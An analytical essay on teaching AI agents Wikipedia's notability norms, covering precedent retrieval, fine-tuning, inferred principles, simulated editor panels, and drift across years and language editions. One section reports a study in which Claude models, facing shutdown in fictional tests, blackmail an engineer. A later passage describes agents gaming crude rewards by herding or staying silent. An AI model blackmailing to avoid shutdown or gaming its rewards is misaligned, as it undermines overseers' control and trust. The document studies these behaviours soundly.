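Newcomers seem to do best when they start with small tasks, get feedback on their own work from a person, learn why their mistakes were mistakes, and build a lasting reputation. The evidence is uneven, and no study tested all four conditions together. Some of them would be fairly easy to provide for an agent.

Tasks of increasing difficulty are the simplest to provide. Developers could first ask an agent whether a single source is independent, then how much of it is about the subject, and only later whether the subject is notable. Training on deletion discussions skips these steps and begins with cases doubtful enough to need a debate.

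Personal feedback is harder for a model to get, because the many corrections in the archive are addressed to other people. Reading that somebody else's source was a press release doesn't show a model which of its own judgments are wrong, and its mistakes may differ from a human beginner's. When editors criticised the advice ChatGPT gave on Jimmy Wales's example draft, a human reviewer who read their replies could have avoided the same errors next time. ChatGPT would not have learned from them unless its developers had added the corrections to its training or instructions.

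Volunteers also have to write the feedback. If each correction takes five minutes, 1,000 corrections take about 83 hours. Editors make that effort for newcomers partly because they hope the newcomers will stay and help. Correcting an agent could be more worthwhile, since its developers could apply one correction to every later case. If they did not, volunteers would have to explain the same thing repeatedly.

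An agent could receive more precise explanations of its mistakes than a person does, because it can keep a full record of its searches, the pages it rejected and the reasons for its verdict. An editor could then point to the exact step that went wrong, such as counting two reprints of one story as separate sources. Human editors seldom write down that much, so their critics have to guess where they went wrong.

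Developers could also have an agent use a watchlist as newcomers do. The agent could privately record its judgment of each new article, then return a few weeks later to see what editors had done with it. This would add no work for volunteers. On its own, though, it would teach the agent to predict outcomes, not necessarily the norms behind them, since an article can survive for reasons that nobody states.

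A lasting reputation is the hardest of the four to transfer. Other editors can check a person's past contributions before deciding how much to trust them, and the person has a reason to protect that record. An agent's account could have an equally public history, if Wikipedia allowed it, but the developers could replace the model behind the account overnight, and the old record would then be weak evidence about the new model. It is also unclear how much people learn from having a reputation. Bryant and colleagues' interviewees valued praise from editors they respected, but the Wikipedia Adventure gave its players public badges and had no measurable effect on their editing.

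When human newcomers stay long enough, their own opinions become part of what "significant coverage" means, and later newcomers have to learn from them. An agent could receive every kind of feedback described here and still only be following other people's standard, unless editors came to treat its judgment as they treat each other's.

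## Ways to teach an agent the community's judgment

Developers could teach an agent editors' standard of notability using past cases, decisions, principles drawn from those decisions, individual editors' votes, or editors' reactions to the agent's own work. An invented discussion shows how much the choice matters.

Seven editors are discussing an article about the Wrenholt Clock Museum. The museum has three sources of any length: a 700-word feature in the regional newspaper, two paragraphs in a national guidebook, and four pages in a magazine for clock collectors. Four editors vote to keep the article because of the newspaper and the magazine. Three vote to delete it because the newspaper is local and the magazine's writer volunteers at the museum. The closer keeps the article.

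### Reasoning from similar cases

An agent can store past cases with their decisions and look up the most similar ones when a new case arrives. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, divide this into three steps, modelled on the way courts use precedent:

1. *Retrieve.* A program converts each case into an embedding and finds the past cases closest to the new one.
2. *Select.* A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent, or as one that doesn't apply because some important circumstance differs.
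3. *Decide.* The new case gets the decision that the selected precedents support.

For the clock museum, the search might return fifteen discussions of small museums. The agent would skip one about a museum that has a whole chapter about it in an academic book, and pick one in which editors argued over a writer's ties to the subject.

Giving a model precedents along with written rules can make it considerably more accurate. Mazzoni and Failla asked two models, Jev and Laya, which rule a comment broke, if any. In six large subreddits, Jev was right 52.7% of the time with the rules alone and 65.1% with five precedents added. Its score rose from 48.4% to 53.6% on a wider range of subreddits, and from 29.4% to 51.6% on Facebook's hate-speech policy, which has 41 categories. Laya's score fell 1.4 points in the large subreddits but rose 1.4 points on the wider range and 9.3 points on Facebook's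 policy.

The researchers also tried giving Jev the text of the rules along with the precedents, but it didn't help. Jev scored 72.5% without the text and 71.1% with it in the large subreddits, and 50.9% and 50.8% on the Facebook policy. These scores aren't comparable with those above because Jev could choose only among rules that appeared in the retrieved cases. An agent restricted in this way will miss anything its precedents don't contain. On the wider range of subreddits, Jev with precedents alone identified the broken rule in only 26.5% of rule-breaking comments.

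In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, tested what happens when the rules change. They built a library of 40,000 posts about hostility between men and women, each labelled with one of four levels of risk. Their program finds the 16 stored posts closest to a new one, and those that are similar enough count as votes for their labels. If none is similar enough, the program sends the new post to a human.

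The researchers then added exemptions to the policy, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their dataset. After they updated the library, its average precision and recall were both about 83%, down from about 84%. A fine-tuned model fell from about 77% to 65%. The comparison favours the library because it received the new labels and the fine-tuned model apparently did not. The results show that changing the labels can replace retraining, but they don't show that retraining would have failed.

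Somebody also has to supply the new labels. After the 2017 decision on secondary schools, an editor updating a library of deletion discussions would have had to search again for sources on each school. Switching every school from "keep" to "delete" would have been wrong, because some of them had good sources.

Chen and Zhang compared precedents with written guidelines for five groups of people. Three were subreddits, where the task was to decide whether moderators would keep a comment, and two were sets of people rating how toxic a post was. In four of the five groups, precedents increased how often language models matched the group's own decisions by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points. Human judges gained 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four. In the fifth, the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous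 comments, which leaves less for precedents to clarify.

In those four groups, the human judges improved only when they had to follow the precedents they had selected. When they could read the same cases and then decide freely, they did no better than judges using the guidelines. Binding precedent fits poorly with Wikipedia, where old discussions are explicitly non-binding and the closers of the schools debate rejected "we always keep these" as an argument. An agent could follow precedents strictly when forming its own verdict and then argue from the sources, but those arguments would be honest only if the agent had matched the cases by their sources.

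Ordinary embeddings would probably match the clock museum with other museums, and perhaps with articles about clocks, but the best precedent might be a brewery whose only long write-up came from a friend of the owner. To find that precedent, the agent needs a library that records who wrote each source, how much it covered and which editors accepted it. The published archives seldom contain this information, so developers would have to build the library from new discussions.

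They would also have to watch for duplicates. If one editor nominated fifty near-identical primary schools in one afternoon, the library would hold fifty votes from a single judgment. Lu and colleagues warn that such clusters magnify any error in the labels. Mazzoni and Failla add that precedents can reproduce past bias, although an editor can at least see which cases an agent relied on.

### Training on decisions

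Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers show it many articles along with the decisions editors reached on them, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those decisions. The model can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words.

The Reddit benchmark *VASTU* (2026) provides evidence that fine-tuning a model works better than giving it instructions. It tested whether models could tell comments in the top 5% of a subreddit's scores from comments in the bottom 70%. The measure was *AUROC*, the probability that a model ranks a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group, so guessing gives 0.5. The best fine-tuned model reached 0.74. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when given a description of the subreddit and the comment being answered. With simple prompts, the language models missed over 80% of the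 comments that a community valued.

Adding three examples from the same subreddit raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.58 to 0.60, so a few examples are a poor substitute for training on thousands. However, the comments date from 2016 and 2017, and models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini might do better. The task was also easier than judging every comment, because it left out those between the two groups.

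Developers have to decide what the model should predict. They usually measure its errors by *log loss*, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the right answer and grows quickly when it is confidently wrong:

Loss = −[*t* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *t*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the predicted probability of "keep" and *t* is the target. If the target is the closer's decision on the clock museum article, *t* is 1. If the target is the share of editors who voted to keep it, *t* is 4/7, or about 0.57.

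| Prediction for "keep" | Loss against the outcome | Loss against the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

When an article divides the editors, training on the vote shares rewards the model for reporting the division, while training on the outcome rewards it for being nearly certain. With vote shares, even the best possible prediction for that article has a loss of 0.68, because no single number can fit both the keep votes and the delete votes.

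The problem is less extreme over many discussions. Suppose the model sees thousands of articles like this one, each editor has a 57% chance of voting to keep each one, and closers follow the majority. Seven such editors would produce a majority for keeping about 65% of the time, so the model would learn to predict 0.65. This is still a forecast of the closer's decision, and it overstates how far editors agree. The gap would widen with more voters in each discussion, because a small majority of opinion would then produce a majority of votes more reliably.

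Vote shares have weaknesses too. Seven votes are compatible with anything from about 25% to 84% support among editors generally. Even that range assumes the seven are a random sample who voted independently, but editors choose which discussions to join and can read the earlier votes. For a better estimate, developers would need many comparable cases, or a panel of editors who judged the museum separately.

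Another form of fine-tuning uses preferences. The model sees two responses, learns a score *s* for each, and turns the difference into a probability that people would prefer response A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Pairing each keep comment on the clock museum with each delete comment gives 4 × 3 = 12 comparisons. If the closer's decision to keep the article determines which comment is better, the keep comment wins all twelve. The comment "seems notable to me" would then rank above the one pointing out that the magazine's writer volunteers at the museum. It would be better to have experienced editors compare the arguments without regard to which side won.

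### Training on reasons

Even a large set of correct decisions may teach a model less than its developers expect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the AI company Anthropic's efforts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and measured how often each misbehaved:

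| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 dilemmas like the test, in which Claude behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which Claude also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same kind, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| A much smaller set, in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

All the training examples showed acceptable behaviour, but those that also gave reasons for it worked much better. On the first test, the advice set did as well as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't improve the audit result, so a developer who had looked only at the first test might have thought the problem was solved.

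The advice examples gave reasons, but they also had a different setting from the test, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. The quality of the reasoning did matter, though. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice set to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%.

Other researchers found similar training less dependable. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training on documents about AI behaviour. Models trained on documents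 about well-behaved AI and models trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored similarly on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a statement of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values if the earlier documents differed. If this holds for notability, one agent might learn from a thousand deletion decisions to protect readers from advertising, while another might learn from the same decisions simply to distrust companies.

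If an agent is trained on deletion discussions, success on more of them is weak evidence that it has learned the community's notability norms. Developers should also test it on subjects absent from the training data and on other tasks, such as advising a museum volunteer which sources to look for.

The method of producing reasons is harder to apply to notability. Claude could improve its own answers because it already understood a good deal about ethics and could check those answers against the constitution. No document records how much coverage editors consider significant. A model writing its own explanations for the clock museum would have to rely on its own judgment of how much is enough, which is what it is supposed to learn from the editors. The editors also split four to three, so there is no agreed answer as there was in the ethical tests.

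Experienced editors would therefore have to write or correct the explanations. If the advice examples were about as long as those in the first set of dilemmas, there were roughly 1,000 of them. Editors would need about 330 hours to produce a similar number of explanations about notability, at 20 minutes each. This is a lot of volunteer time, but not impossible, and developers could start with the fullest arguments already in the archive.

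### Working back from decisions to principles

In constitutional AI, developers write down principles and train a model to follow them. *Inverse constitutional AI* starts from the decisions and looks for principles that would explain them:

1. A language model reads past decisions and proposes principles that could have produced each one.
2. A program groups similar proposals and removes duplicates.
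3. A model applies each remaining principle to other past cases, and the researchers discard those that don't help it reproduce the decisions.
4. The researchers give the final list to a model and check how well it predicts decisions that played no part in steps 1 to 3.

The clock museum discussion might suggest "A long feature in a local newspaper is enough", "Ignore a writer's unpaid connection to the subject" or "Keep museums". All three fit the outcome, but the keep voters may not believe that a writer's unpaid connection should be ignored. They may have accepted the magazine article because they trusted the magazine's editors to check it. Only other cases can show which principles Wikipedia editors follow, and some principles may always occur together, which would make them impossible to tell apart this way.

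Researchers can estimate how much of the judgment a list recovers by comparing it with a model trained directly on the decisions:

Share recovered = (score with principles − score without) / (score of trained model − score without)

If an agent correctly predicts 60% of decisions without the list and 72% with it, while a fine-tuned model predicts 80%, the list closes 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. The rest of the gap may come from knowledge missing from the list, or from closers' habits that have little to do with notability.

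Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison on Reddit, using phrases instead of principles. Their program learned to score fragments of comments by splitting each comment into two parts at random, scoring the parts separately and adding the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment. Scoring every run of three words and averaging the results gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that read whole comments. Guessing gives 0.5, so the short phrases recovered 0.33/0.40, or about 82%, of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

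It is possible to recover most of the predictions without finding the norm. On r/politics, the word "Russian" had a score of 0.96, compared with an average of 0.56 across subreddits, because users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. The moderators presumably objected to the accusations, not the word. "Do not accuse other users of being foreign agents" would be a better principle, and moderators could say whether they agreed with it.

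The main attraction of inferring principles is that editors can read the list, strike out a principle such as "Keep museums" and correct the rest. They can't do that with the numbers inside a fine-tuned model. They can also change a single principle when the community changes its mind.

The results still depend on whoever applies the list. An instruction like "Ignore trivial coverage" helps only if the reader already knows what editors consider trivial, and a model may supply that knowledge without anyone noticing. One could test this by giving the list to people who have never edited Wikipedia. If they do much worse than the model, the list still leaves out part of the judgment.

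Publishing the list could also change the norm, because an editor who reads that articles about museums with one long local news feature usually survive deletion may start citing that as a rule. Jbhunley objected to formalising the schools custom for a similar reason.

### Simulating a panel of editors

The methods so far usually produce one verdict for the whole community, while *jury learning* models each member separately. Developers train a model on individual votes to predict how each person would judge a new item. They choose what kinds of people should sit on a panel, draw members at random from each group and combine their predicted votes. Repeating the draw many times shows how much the verdict depends on who is chosen.

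Suppose such a model has learned that lenient editors would have an 80% chance of keeping the clock museum and strict editors a 30% chance. A panel of two lenient and five strict editors would give it average support of

(2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3) / 7 ≈ 0.44

With five lenient editors and two strict ones, support would be about 0.66. The first panel might resemble the regulars at AfD, and the second the editors who write about museums. Both forecasts could be accurate yet lead to opposite verdicts. The model can't determine whose judgment counts as the community's, so somebody has to decide.

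Indirect evidence suggests that treating groups separately helps. Both of Chen and Zhang's groups of toxicity raters had seen toxic content online, but only one had been a target of it. Giving a language model precedents from the relevant group improved its match with that group by 23.6 points for the observers and 20.8 points for the targets. The experiment doesn't show that one group's precedents would have failed for the other. In *VASTU*, separate models for each subreddit were only slightly better than one model trained on all of them, scoring 0.74 versus 0.73 for the strongest type of model. A general model may do nearly as well when members mostly agree.

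Mayfield and Black's archive includes usernames, so developers could train a model to predict how individual editors would vote in deletion discussions. They would have plenty of votes from the regulars but very few from most other participants. The model would have to infer how those participants judge from whatever they share with editors who have voted more. The votes would also come only from discussions that people chose to join. Someone who votes only to keep articles about museums would look like a committed inclusionist, even if they privately agreed with most other nominations for deletion.

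A simulated panel also can't investigate anything. If one of the seven editors had found a book chapter about the clock museum, the three who voted to delete might have changed their minds. Averaging the editors' predicted first reactions leaves out the part of the discussion that could have led to a better decision. The panel would have to vote again after each new source, and to predict the effect, the model would need examples of editors changing their votes.

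Another objection to using real people's records this way is that editors wrote their comments in public but did not agree to have a program cast votes in their style. Developers could reduce the risk of misrepresenting someone by reporting only the panel's overall split, never a prediction for a named editor, but they would still not have the editors' consent.

### Learning from corrections and sanctions

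An agent could also learn from how editors respond to its work, such as by undoing an edit, explaining a mistake, warning the agent or blocking its account. Developers could use these responses as rewards and penalties to train the model, or store the corrections for the agent to consult later.

These responses carry different amounts of information. Suppose the agent had recommended deleting the clock museum. The closer's decision to keep it would not show that the agent had judged badly, since three editors agreed with the agent. An editor's reply that the agent had missed the magazine article would identify a specific mistake. A block would show that editors considered something unacceptable, but that might be the agent's tone or the number of its comments rather than its view of museums.

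A crude reward would teach the agent the wrong behavior. If the agent loses a point whenever it ends up on the losing side, it can do well by waiting until six people have voted and joining the majority. If it loses a point only when someone rebukes it, the safest policy is to say nothing. Developers would have to reward useful contributions, such as finding a source that other editors accept, but an agent might learn to exploit that reward too. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that training on good reasoning prevents a model from exploiting its rewards.

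Kim and colleagues' classifiers learned a good deal from Reddit's removal records, which are a kind of sanction. But those records were collected in bulk and cover penalties for other people's comments, so they don't show how well an agent would learn from sparse responses to its own actions. The classifiers also flagged harmless comments containing the word "mod", which suggests a likely failure in which an agent that learns from sanctions learns to avoid annoying the people who can impose them.

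Corrections are most valuable for mistakes that nobody anticipated. The agent's instructions might not mention that a collectors' magazine lets museum volunteers write about their own museums, but an editor who knows this can point it out. The agent should learn the reason for the correction, so that it checks who wrote any article it later finds in a specialist magazine instead of only rejecting this one magazine.

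### Which tests each method could meet

None of the experiments above tested these methods on newly nominated Wikipedia articles. The following is therefore an estimate of what each could do in the four tests if developers had suitable data and the agent could search for sources:

| Method | Predicting outcomes | Judging a fresh article | Giving acceptable reasons | Tracking disagreement and change |
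|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedents | Yes | Yes, if the library describes the sources | Partly, by showing how editors treated similar sources | Both, if the library stores votes and someone keeps it current |
| Fine-tuning on outcomes | Yes | Partly, with a risk of learning from appearances | No | Neither, without other targets and retraining |
| Fine-tuning on vote shares and reasons | Yes | Probably | Probably | Disagreement, but change only after retraining |
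| Inferred principles | Partly | Partly | Yes, once editors have approved the principles | Change, but not the size of a disagreement |
| Simulated panel | Yes | Partly | No | Disagreement, but change only with new votes |
| Corrections and sanctions | Partly | Partly | Yes, if editors explain their corrections | Change, at the speed at which editors respond |

These methods can be combined. An agent could learn from editors' explanations, look up recent precedents for a case, and use a simulated panel to estimate how divided editors would be. Most of the methods could use the same records. The record for the clock museum would need to include the date, the three sources, which editors accepted each source and why, and the four-to-three split. If the archive stored only "keep", it would be of little use for anything except fine-tuning on outcomes.

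## Disagreement, change over time and differences between language editions

These methods all assume that editors share a standard the agent can learn. The seven editors who split four to three over the clock museum may have been applying different standards. Some editors lean toward keeping articles and others toward deleting them, editors voted differently in 2006 than in 2013, and Wikipedia's other language editions have their own rules and habits. A designer therefore has to decide whose judgment an agent should follow, and from which year.

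### Two voting camps

*Beyond Notability. Collective Deliberation on Content Inclusion in Wikipedia* (Taraborelli and Ciampaglia, 2010) looked for biases in how groups of editors decide what to delete. According to Mayfield and Black, the study used 223,000 discussions from 2003 to 2010 and grouped editors by their voting records. Two groups, roughly the inclusionists and the deletionists, described the records well. Individual editors kept the same leaning from one discussion to the next.

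Huq and Ciampaglia later sorted editors with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits several overlapping bell curves to their voting records and estimates which curve each editor belongs to. They found strong and weak versions of both camps. The mix of camps in a discussion strongly predicted its outcome.

Editors choose which discussions to join, so these results show lasting differences in how editors vote more clearly than in the standards they apply. Comparing editors who voted on the same articles would remove much of this problem.

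The outcome of a deletion discussion can depend on who turns up. Suppose 60% of all editors would keep a certain article. If three editors chosen at random vote, there is a 35% chance that most of them will want to delete it. With fifteen voters, the chance is still 21%. Real discussions are usually closer to the smaller size, with an average of 4.3 votes in the ten years to 2018.

According to a follow-up analysis of about 200,000 discussions, quoted in Joho the Blog's *Visualizing Wikipedia deletions* (2011), decisions to delete tended to be fairly unanimous, but many decisions to keep came from discussions that had leaned towards deletion. Since closers almost never overrule a majority of two or more for deletion, most of these discussions probably leaned that way only narrowly or temporarily. In other cases, editors may have failed to reach consensus, so the article stayed by default.

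### Copying, or seeing the same evidence

Taraborelli and Ciampaglia also reported *herding*, in which later voters follow earlier ones. *Social and Language Influence in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Debates* (Wang, 2023) summarises their finding as follows: when one kind of vote was unusually common early in a discussion, it tended to be unusually common later too. Mayfield and Black's doubt about first votes also applies here, since later voters may agree with earlier ones only because they are all looking at the same article.

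These explanations are hard to tell apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose each new voter takes the votes so far, adds one imaginary "keep" and one imaginary "delete", picks one at random and copies it. If the first vote is to keep, the second voter picks from two keeps and one delete, and so has a two-in-three chance of voting to keep.

Now suppose that voters never look at each other's votes, and that articles range evenly from those no editor would keep to those every editor would. A first vote to keep suggests that the article is one of the better ones, and the chance that the second voter will also want to keep it is two in three. The two processes give the same probabilities for every later vote too, so researchers could not tell them apart from any number of votes alone. They would need other information, such as how good the article's sources were.

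The order of the votes provides a partial test of whether voters simply follow whoever voted first. Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010), in *Governance in Social Media*, studied 2,794 elections for Wikipedia administrators, in which people also vote publicly, one after another, over about a week. If voters simply followed the first vote, a candidate whose first five votes were three in favour and then two against should do better than one with the same votes in the opposite order. The first few votes did predict the result, but with a few exceptions, the researchers found no strong evidence that their order mattered.

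That is evidence against simple herding, at least when editors are judging people. It does not rule out the copying in the invented example, where only the running total matters. Successful candidates also received an average of 52 supporting votes, so one early vote was far more likely to be outweighed than in a typical deletion discussion.

Leskovec and colleagues also examined how people who had voted in several hundred elections responded to the share of support a candidate had received so far. Some supported candidates readily and others rarely. The researchers warn that an average curve may not be typical of any individual voter. Similarly, an agent trained to imitate the average Wikipedia editor could behave unlike any actual editor.

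Wang looked at individual votes in 383,918 deletion discussions and calculated how often the next voter agreed with the majority so far. If voters follow the herd, agreement should rise as the majority's votes accumulate. Wang's preliminary results were mixed, with some signs of "anti-herding", especially in longer debates. Those debates may be long because editors disagreed, so they are not a fair sample.

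Wang proposed a laboratory experiment in which people would read altered versions of the same debates, such as versions with more links to outside pages. A similar experiment could show whether editors copy earlier votes, by giving them the same article and sources but reversing the early votes. The answer would affect how much an agent can learn from a vote. Eight votes to delete an article are strong evidence of agreement if the editors judged it separately, but they represent only two opinions if the last six editors copied the first two. Training on vote shares would treat both cases alike.

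### Drift in the English archive

Mayfield and Black found that votes to delete fell from a peak of 64.1% of all votes in 2006 to a low of 47.0% in 2013. The share then rose slightly and settled below the early peak. Discussions also shrank, from an average of 6.9 votes in 2006 to 4.3 in later years. In the early years, votes outnumbered links to policies, guidelines and essays by more than ten to one, but by 2018 there was almost one link for every vote.

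The fall in votes to delete may reflect a change in the articles rather than more tolerant editors. If administrators removed more of the hopeless articles by quicker routes, the rest would attract fewer votes to delete even if editors' standards stayed the same. Editors could also have been voting more often to merge or redirect. The growth in links may partly reflect a change in how people write rather than more care about rules, since an editor can apply a guideline without linking to it.

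The evidence that the rules themselves changed is firmer. *The convergence of notability and verifiability on Wikipedia* traces the reliance on sources to physics enthusiasts who were writing articles about their own unorthodox theories. Editors responded by making a theory's notability depend on whether sources about it existed. The later decisions on athletes, broadcasters and schools, described above, also put more weight on sources.

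MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* describes research finding that about a third of formal requests for comment go unresolved, partly because of excessive bickering and poorly worded arguments. An agent may find no settled answer to those questions from any year.

A model trained on the whole archive learns a blend of standards that may match no period. Suppose the archive has 900 discussions of schools from before a change in the norm, when editors kept 95% of them, and 100 from afterwards, when they kept half. A model that recognises only the topic will learn that schools have a 90.5% chance of survival:

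(900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 0.905

For a school nominated today, the right figure is 50%.

Researchers usually test a model on randomly chosen discussions, which would hide the mistake here because about nine in ten come from the old period, and always answering "keep" is right about 90% of the time. That answer is right only half the time if they train the model on the earlier discussions and test it on the later ones.

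Mayfield and Black split a random sample of discussions into ten parts and tested their model on each part after training it on the other nine. Because they did not divide the data by date, their accuracy of 93.5% was measured on discussions from the same years as the training data. The snapshot from 2023 and 2024 that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke collected would be a good test of whether the model is as accurate on later discussions.

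A better design would train a model on discussions up to 2010 and test it on 2011, then train up to 2011 and test on 2012, and so on. A sudden drop in accuracy would mark a year when something changed. To check whether the norm had changed, researchers could ask current editors to judge some of the older cases again, using only the sources available at the time. If their verdicts differed from the original ones, it probably had.

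### Who decides on the Chinese Wikipedia

Each language edition sets its own rules on who may close a deletion discussion, how long it lasts and how to assess consensus. Gao and Ji examined all 47,030 discussions on the Chinese Wikipedia from 2020 to 2024. The typical case had two participants, and 31% had only one, usually the nominator. Six administrators made at least 85% of the substantive decisions every year. The busiest closed 6,312 cases in 2023, more than 17 a day.

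In 2020, the share of cases ending in deletion ranged from 53% to 90%, depending on which administrator closed them. Administrators may choose different kinds of cases to close, which could explain some of that range.

Gao and Ji therefore also compared closings with votes in the 5,920 cases that had at least two identifiable votes. Closers went against the majority in 13.3% of these cases in 2021 and 4.2% in 2024. Over the five years, they deleted articles against a majority for keeping 196 times and kept articles against a majority for deleting 104 times. The two administrators who dominated closings by the end overruled majorities about equally often, but one mostly did so to delete articles and the other mostly to keep them. If one of them became more active relative to the other, a model could wrongly infer that the community's norm had changed.

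Biographies made up 24% of nominations. Lists and sports articles were deleted most often (about 85% and 84%), and articles on science and events least often (about 74% and 73%). Xiao's group found that articles on events and places tended to survive on the English Wikipedia, but 81% of Chinese discussions about geography ended in deletion. This does not show that the two communities' standards differ, because they may have nominated very different places.

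Gao and Ji searched the discussions for words associated with common reasons:

| Reason mentioned | No consensus | Kept | Merged, redirected or moved | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notability | 39.8% | 35.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| Lack of reliable sources | 23.6% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Advertising | 7.8% | 9.8% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Another article to merge into | 6.6% | 4.2% | 50.0% | – |

Editors mentioned notability most often in discussions where they failed to agree, so a mention of it is a weak predictor of which side will win. In 25.7% of deletions, the closer gave no reason, often writing only "Delete", so an agent could learn the outcome from these cases but not the reason for it.

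In the Chinese edition, editors who write the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong outnumber those who write the simplified characters used in mainland China, which has blocked the site since 2015. Gao and Ji found that traditional-script editors cast 62.8% of the votes to keep articles but only 49.3% of the votes to delete them, which suggests that the groups differ somewhat in leaning or in access to sources. But the researchers found no consistent bias in outcomes against either group, and closers were no more likely to overrule one than the other.

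In 6.6% of these discussions that ended in keeping the article, editors argued that another language's Wikipedia already had it. Editors who accept this argument are relying on another community's judgment, and translating an article can have the same effect without any discussion.

### WikiVault on the Korean Wikipedia

WikiVault is an editing tool built on a large language model. A Korean Wikipedia editor developed it with support from Wikimedia Korea, the local association, and it became available in May 2025. It can translate English articles into Korean, adapting links, citations and templates, or draft new articles from web searches, but nearly all its users chose translation. Users have to switch the tool on in their settings and are responsible for reviewing its output. The software tags every edit made with it.

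Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, used those tags to measure the tool's contribution up to 23 February 2026:

| | Korean Wikipedia | Made with WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added (million bytes) | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

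Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried it, so most were experienced editors doing far more than they could before.

Song and colleagues tracked what happened to the articles afterwards by pairing each one with a similar article that nobody had edited with WikiVault. They matched 4,360 new articles by week of creation and broad topic, and required both articles in each pair to have an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and 65% longer twelve weeks later. They were about 14 percentage points more likely to have some text removed in the week they were created, but only two points more likely the week after.

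For 1,767 existing articles, the researchers also matched the pairs on length, readership and editing over the previous four weeks. In the week after a WikiVault edit, these articles were 8.2 percentage points more likely than their matches to be edited again and 5.4 percentage points more likely to lose text. Both differences had faded by the fourth week, when the articles were still 2.6 times as long as their matches.

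The text mostly lasted, but that is weak evidence that the community approved of it. One interviewee counted 3,366 translations still waiting for review. Editors set up a team to work through the backlog, and on 23 February 2026 the community introduced a daily limit on each person's use of the tool.

The measurements show that translated material grew, but the evidence that English editorial standards arrived with it comes from interviews with ten of the 55 users. These ten volunteered or were recruited through other participants, and one later joined the research team. One interviewee, an administrator, had begun to see more editors treat English Wikipedia's article styles as "100% correct". The administrator also thought that calling an athlete "one of the world's best" broke the Korean edition's neutrality rule even with a source, though the English edition might accept it.

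Others said they relied on English editors' choice of sources. One considered those editors well trained in evaluating references and generally did not question them. Another could not easily get hold of printed works from Korea, and said of the English article's sources, "Ultimately, you have to trust it." A third found the English article on Malaysia well written but doubted that it covered what Korean readers needed to know.

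Interviewees also described resistance from editors who worried that the site would become a mirror of English Wikipedia, and the community organised an event to write about local subjects. One participant had the impression that "Featured Article" status, the highest quality rating, increasingly required material found only in the Korean edition. When the same person had WikiVault draft an article on a Korean stew, it supplied blogs and columns that Wikipedia would not accept as sources.

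Song and colleagues found no overall drop in the creation of articles without an English counterpart. The tool seems to have added English material without displacing local work, though they caution that this might change if many more people used it.

None of this directly measures notability judgments, but translating an article carries over the English community's decision to have it, or at least its failure to delete it. Researchers could test whether the Korean standard has changed by comparing how often Korean editors nominate these translations for deletion, and how often they delete them, with the rates for similar articles written by hand. They could also look for changes in how editors judge subjects that WikiVault has not covered.

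### Whose judgment an agent should follow

When editors disagree, an agent's designer can have it follow the majority, report how opinion is divided, or apply the written rule. For the clock museum, the agent would recommend "keep", report a four-to-three split, or check each source against the guideline.

Following the majority in archived discussions fits how Wikipedia works, since its rules are meant to reflect what most editors practise and closers seldom go against the votes. Lam and colleagues also found that larger and more varied groups made better decisions, which is some reason to trust a broad majority over any single view. But the archived majorities reflect only the editors who took part, chiefly a small group of regulars, so an agent that followed them might give those regulars' preferences more weight than the community ever agreed to.

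The written rule stays the same whichever editors join a discussion. Anyone can read it, and the wider community has had a chance to object to it. An agent that follows the rule over local habit can correct that habit, as the closers of the schools debate tried to do, and is fair to newcomers who have read only the guideline. But it will also apply the rule where editors have good reasons not to, or where the page is out of date. The rule often doesn't settle the question. For example, the guideline doesn't establish whether a magazine is still independent of a museum if one of its writers volunteers there.

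When editors are divided, reporting the spread of their views is the most accurate of the three options. It shows a closer which cases need more attention and leaves the decision to people. A designer can also work out the majority view from the spread, but not the reverse. This seems the best default for an agent that only advises, provided the agent mentions any conflict with the written rule.

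An agent that has to act still needs a cut-off. Suppose nominating an article that deserves to stay does three times as much harm as leaving one that should go. Treating the share of editors who would delete the article as the chance that it should go, the agent should nominate it only if

share who would delete > 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

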